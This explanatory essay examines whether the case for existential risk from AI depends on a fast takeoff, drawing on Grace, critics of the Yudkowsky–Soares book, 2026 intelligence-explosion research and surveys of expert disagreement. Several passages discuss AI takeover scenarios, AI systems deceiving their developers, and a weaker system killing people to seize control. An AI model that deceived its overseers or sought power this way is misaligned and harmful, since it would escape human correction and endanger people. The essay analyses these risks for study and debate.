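In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) reduced the usual case for existential risk from AI to three claims and looked for gaps in each. The claims are that superhuman AI systems will probably have goals, that those goals will probably lead to a future about as bad for humans as an empty universe, and that the systems will be able to take control. She gave two routes to control, either of which would be enough. The systems might destroy humanity rapidly, or they might gradually gain power and resources through their far greater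 intelligence.

Many of Grace's objections do not concern speed. For example, an AI system might pursue a goal the way a person tries to make Walmart profitable, without seizing every possible means. Its values might also differ only slightly from ours. Some writers argue that leaving out one element of human values, such as boredom, would ruin the future. Grace compared this to leaving the nose off a face, a mistake that a child drawing from memory might make but image-generating programs almost never make. If she is right about goals, even a very fast takeoff might do little harm.

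Her objections to the claim about control do bear on speed. She argued that humans are powerful mainly because they share and store discoveries, and much less because of individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. She therefore did not expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo a whole society. Grace took this as a reason to doubt that a few superhuman systems would rapidly take over, but added that they might still take power in the long run if nothing else changed.

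Several researchers published a response to Grace, but a commenter thought they had answered the wrong argument. The commenter believed Grace had made a good case that things would go fine given a slow takeoff, while the researchers treated her as arguing that things would go fine if AI never became dangerously capable. A critic can answer the argument about capability by showing that people will keep building better systems, but this does not rebut the argument about slow takeoff, which already assumes that they will.

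One of the researchers replied that Grace's essay gave reasons to expect a slow takeoff but no reasons why it would be safe. He doubted that slowness would help much, because AI systems might still deceive their developers or pursue whatever people can measure. The commenter then agreed that the essay was not about the safety of a slow takeoff, but thought it raised more interesting disagreements when read as if it were.

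The commenter had moved from "AI will not take over rapidly" to "things will go fine", a conclusion that Grace had not drawn. After they cleared this up, the remaining question was how much a slow takeoff would help, and Grace's essay contains part of an answer. If people keep getting tools based on the latest AI, independent AI systems may never be far ahead of people who use those tools. People would then lose control more slowly and could offset the loss by subsidizing human work or putting AI systems at a disadvantage in the economy. She also pointed out that AI systems may earn nothing for themselves, since the proceeds would go to their owners. These are reasons to think that a gradual loss of control is avoidable, but she applied them mainly to systems around human level.

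The commenter also questioned the response's assumption that people would have to reach a completely safe and stable state. The yearly risk might instead fall fast enough for the total to stay low. If the risk of catastrophe were 1% in the first decade and halved every decade after that, the total would stay below 2% however long humanity lasted, whereas a constant risk would keep adding up. The researcher accepted this as a weakness in the response. A slow takeoff could therefore be fairly safe without ever becoming perfectly safe, provided people learn to manage AI faster than it becomes more dangerous.

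### Whether *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* needs an intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book drew a similar dispute, this time because a critic thought its argument depended on a fast takeoff. In an early version of her review, Collier complained that the book barely mentions an intelligence explosion, which she considered "load-bearing for everything that follows."

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Harms tested this against a list of the book's main claims from another review. According to the list, superintelligence is possible and will eventually arrive, AI minds are alien and hard to understand, training cannot make them reliably kind, and nearly any AI system will want power. The list also includes the "only one try" argument, a prediction of near-certain extinction, and a call for governments to halt large-scale AI development.

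Harms thought that the claims about what AI systems will be like do not depend on takeoff speed. He allowed that if progress is slow, people may learn to align AI before it becomes dangerous, even though they cannot now. He guessed that Collier thought the "only one try" argument required an intelligence explosion, and he defended the argument without assuming one.

Collier's published review no longer contains the phrase "load-bearing for everything that follows." In it, she reports that Yudkowsky does not think his arguments depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagrees. She now objects to the strength of the book's conclusion, because without "some radical discontinuity" she finds it very hard to believe that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. She accepts that AI systems could take over the world and notes that many researchers worry about this without expecting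 a single system to race ahead.

Her review still calls an intelligence explosion "essential" to Yudkowsky's claim that a superintelligence will inevitably want to kill everyone. In his older writings, an AI system's values would change drastically as it improved itself, so its designers' instructions would not survive. That argument requires rapid self-improvement, or at least a great deal of it. The book gives a different reason to expect bad goals. Developers "grow" modern AI systems through training and cannot write values into them by hand. This could be a problem even if superintelligence took fifty years to arrive, so Harms is right that the book's argument about goals does not need an explosion.

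Collier finds it suspicious that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI systems by hand. This is a fair reason to examine the newer argument carefully, but the argument could be sound even if he reached the conclusion before he had the argument. Her more direct objection is that developers train today's most advanced systems on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking, so "grown" systems might be less alien than the book suggests. That objection is also unrelated to takeoff speed.

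Collier and Harms also disagreed about *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and other forecasters. Collier said that even its supporters expect several competing AI systems to become more capable and more power-seeking over years, which would give people plenty of chances to catch them. Harms replied that the competition in the scenario mostly makes matters worse, and that people lose control because they fail to stop in time. He added that the forecasters arrived at an intelligence explosion by extending predictable trends, so steady progress does not rule one out. Both accept that people would have chances to act in this scenario, but they disagree about how much those chances would help.

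A participant in the discussion below Harms's reply doubted that any single system would ever be decisive. He compared AI to genetic engineering that slowly produces people who are healthier, stronger and more intelligent than everyone else. Such people would gradually gain more wealth and more of the top jobs in companies and governments, until they ran the world without having seized it. He expected AI systems to gain control in a similar way, and thought this made the risk far more manageable, because people could correct mistakes along the way. Another participant replied that the point of no return might come long before AI systems were in charge. He noted that much of the stock market's value now depends on investment in AI, which was not the case five years earlier, and that critics already use this as an argument against a ban.

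Shlegeris located the gap in the book more precisely. His review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, points out that Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, and sometimes leave out the condition about techniques. He had a good deal of sympathy for the claim with the condition. To get from there to the claim without it, he thought, they need one of two further assumptions:

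- Superintelligence will arrive in a world much like today's, either because it comes very soon or because weaker AI changes little before then.
- The world may be very different by then, but the differences will not improve humanity's chances.

The assumption that the world will be much like today's is closely tied to takeoff speed. Shlegeris had once argued for AI risk on that assumption himself, shortly before he began to change his mind about how fast the takeoff would be. He thought that Yudkowsky and Soares instead assume that differences from today's world will not help, and that they barely defend this assumption. He rejected it because he expected researchers to have years of experience with powerful but weaker systems, and many opportunities to reduce the risk.

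How much these assumptions matter depends on how strong a conclusion one wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe 95% of the time in a world like today's and 30% of the time in a world that weaker AI had already changed. If *q* is the probability that the world is still like today's, the total risk is

0.95*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.65*q*

| Conclusion | How sure we must be that the world will still be like today's |
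|---|---|
| The risk is at least 90% | About 92% sure |
| The risk is at least 50% | About 31% sure |
| The risk is at least 10% | No minimum |

On these figures, a person who claims near-certain doom has to be nearly certain about speed as well, as Collier argued, while someone who claims only a serious risk can leave speed open. If Yudkowsky and Soares could show that the changed world also has a 95% risk, their conclusion would not depend on speed either.

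Shlegeris endorsed the weaker claim that it is unclear whether humanity will survive. He saw several reasons for hope, but none was airtight, and many required every company with dangerous models to use safety measures competently. In the discussion below the review, he pointed out that "We might be okay" is a valid objection to the claim that AI is almost guaranteed to cause an existential catastrophe, but not to the claim that it might.

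Another commenter thought Shlegeris's position was itself optimistic about time, because AI assistance would have to take alignment research from something like alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. The disagreement is partly about speed, since the plan would sound less strange with thirty years. It is also about how difficult alignment is, since three years might be plenty if the task were more like flying a blimp.

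A more gradual takeoff could make an AI takeover deadlier. Shlegeris expected a system that was barely able to take over to kill more people, on average, than a vastly more capable one. The weaker system might have to kill people to take what it wanted, even if it preferred not to, whereas the stronger one could take it without killing them. However, he also thought the arguments for extremely misaligned goals were less convincing for the weaker system.

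### The 2026 dispute over an intelligence explosion

Most of the argument over the book concerned a future takeoff, but by the summer of 2026 people were arguing about whether it had begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading developers believed machines had started to accelerate their own development, and suggested that this might be the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

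In September, the writer Ramez Naam questioned this in an essay called *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He saw little or no improvement in the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, gives a more detailed reason for doubt. It models the feedback loops through which better AI could lead to still better AI. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

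In the simplest case, a product below 1 means that each round of improvement is smaller than the last, so the gains run out, as in Thorstad's example of diminishing returns. With a product above 1, each round is larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated that the loops are not currently strong enough to sustain acceleration, although they seem to be getting stronger. They also distinguish AI that improves broadly from AI that gets better only at tests of AI research.

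These findings concern the pace and breadth of progress. A sceptic could use them as evidence against an intelligence explosion in 2026, but would need a further argument to conclude that existential risk is low. Cunningham and colleagues do not draw that conclusion in their summary, and they leave open the possibility that the loops will become strong enough later.

On 28 September, 22 researchers published a paper that does discuss risk. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes their argument. Only a few thousand people now develop the most advanced AI. If AI could do all of this work, companies could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions of researchers, and years of progress might happen within months.

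The paper cites Anthropic's report that in August its AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' result, because even if that 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The rapid growth in AI's share is better evidence of where the process may be heading than of how much AI has already sped up research.

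InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the paper, lists the paper's three groups of dangers. AI might gain abilities faster than society can adapt, which could lead to pandemics, attacks on infrastructure and job market upheaval. People might permanently lose control of automated research and the systems it produces. A small lead might give one company or country a decisive advantage, and even the prospect of this could start an international conflict. The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, adds that the researchers consider human extinction the most extreme possible result of losing control.

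According to InfoCom, the researchers acknowledge that limited computing hardware, tasks that are hard to automate, and diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. They warn about what could happen if one occurs. In the notation used earlier, with *F* now standing for an intelligence explosion, they argue that P(*X* | *F*) is high enough to justify preparation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether the conditions for *F* exist today.

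A reader could therefore accept both papers. Some of the dangers on the researchers' list, such as AI-assisted pandemics, do not require an explosion, so they remain even if the calculation is right. A frightening description of an explosion is also not evidence that one is coming.

### Whether people who doubt one also doubt the other

News reports sometimes assume that people who expect gradual progress also expect it to be safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as having long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and be made safe. In September he said he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term," and warned that most people could die.

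He had already explained in 2019 how a gradual takeoff could end in catastrophe, so his warning was less of a conversion than the description suggests. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, repeat a Wikipedia figure that puts his estimate of the risk of extinction from uncontrolled superintelligence at 50%. His view seems to have changed most on how soon people might lose control.

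Amadori and colleagues found that doubts about speed and risk often go together. They divided experts into three camps based on public statements. One expects the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate the world. Another expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. The third expects AI to replace much human work without causing a catastrophe or overturning the world order. Members of this third camp typically expect slower progress.

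This pattern results partly from how Amadori and colleagues drew the categories. The last camp excludes experts who expect slow progress followed by extinction, so its size does not indicate how common that combination is. Their account of extinction does include people gradually handing over control. There are also exceptions among people who expect fast progress. Amadori and colleagues place Amodei and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, in the camp that expects no catastrophe, based on their optimistic essays. Yet they also list Amodei's estimate of the chance of extinction, including from deliberate misuse, as 10–25%, so he does not fit neatly into that camp.

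The two camps that expect superintelligence soon largely agree about speed but disagree about whether its developers will be able to control it. That is a question about risk, and a better forecast of the takeoff would not settle it.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which first appeared in December 2025, looked more closely at where experts' arguments conflict. It used several language models to analyse the views of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, in episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. In the September 2026 revision, the models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, excluded pairs from the same person, and classified 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs as contradictory.

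The models then identified "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. About 40% of these concerned causes, such as whether a certain safeguard would work, while 26% concerned forecasts, 19% present or past facts, and 11% values. Forecasts include predictions about speed, but more of the root disagreements concerned causes, which suggests that the two sides would still disagree about a great deal if they agreed on a date.

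The study's comparison of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy shows this in detail. LeCun argued that catastrophic risks are manageable because AI will develop gradually and people will find countermeasures. He expected breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody would keep a decisive advantage. He also expected people to have AI assistants that would block persuasive messages from hostile systems, as a filter blocks spam. In a separate interview, Yampolskiy in effect answered that there is no second chance after an existential failure. He compared permanent control of superintelligence to keeping the most complex program ever written free of errors for a century or more.

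Koçak and colleagues traced their dispute to three root disagreements:

- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace
- whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether the history of successful countermeasures applies to dangers that people cannot recover from

Speed was important to this dispute because four smaller disagreements depended on whether progress would be gradual. But even if Yampolskiy came to agree with LeCun that it would be, they would still disagree about recovery and countermeasures. LeCun does better here than many sceptics because he says why he thinks a gradual and distributed takeoff would be safe. Across the whole podcast, 76% of conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise.

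The study measures conflicts between arguments, and a frequent guest can supply several arguments, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of experts who expect slow progress also think the risk is low. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they were checking how well the models had summarized each speaker's reasoning, not whether the models had classified the disagreements correctly. Podcast guests are also a poor sample of AI researchers.

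In an older project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk in 2023 and asked them for probabilities. The worried participants were experts in the field, while the sceptics were mainly forecasters with strong records. In the institute's 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Koçak and colleagues note that in this project, as in theirs, people disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts and much less about morals.

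The groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years, over which the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause severe harm and the median worrier gave 40%. If the yearly risk behind the sceptics' 0.12% stayed constant, it would add up to about 1.5% over a thousand years. Many sceptics may therefore have doubted that disaster would come this century but been much less confident that later centuries would be safe. However, the comparison is seriously weakened because the thousand-year question also counted large falls in population and very low well-being, which people might recover from, so the sceptics' 30% is not an estimate of existential risk.

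In an earlier survey, in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett received answers from 75 researchers at organizations working on AI safety and governance. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide the probability among several explanations. One explanation was a hostile system that quickly became capable of dominating the world, as in Bostrom's book. Others included Christiano's two stories, war, and misuse. Respondents disagreed widely about which was most likely, and many were unsure of their own answers.

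Answers of this kind show how much of the risk a sceptic would remove by ruling out a rapid takeover. If a researcher puts the total risk at 10% and attributes a fifth of it to a single, fast-rising system, ruling out that system leaves a risk of about 8%. If the researcher attributes nine tenths of the risk to that system, about 1% is left. The survey shows that specialists who worried about AI in 2021 did not all have the same catastrophe in mind. However, it covered people who already worked on these dangers, and it predates most of the AI systems now in use, so it does not show how researchers in general would divide the risk today.
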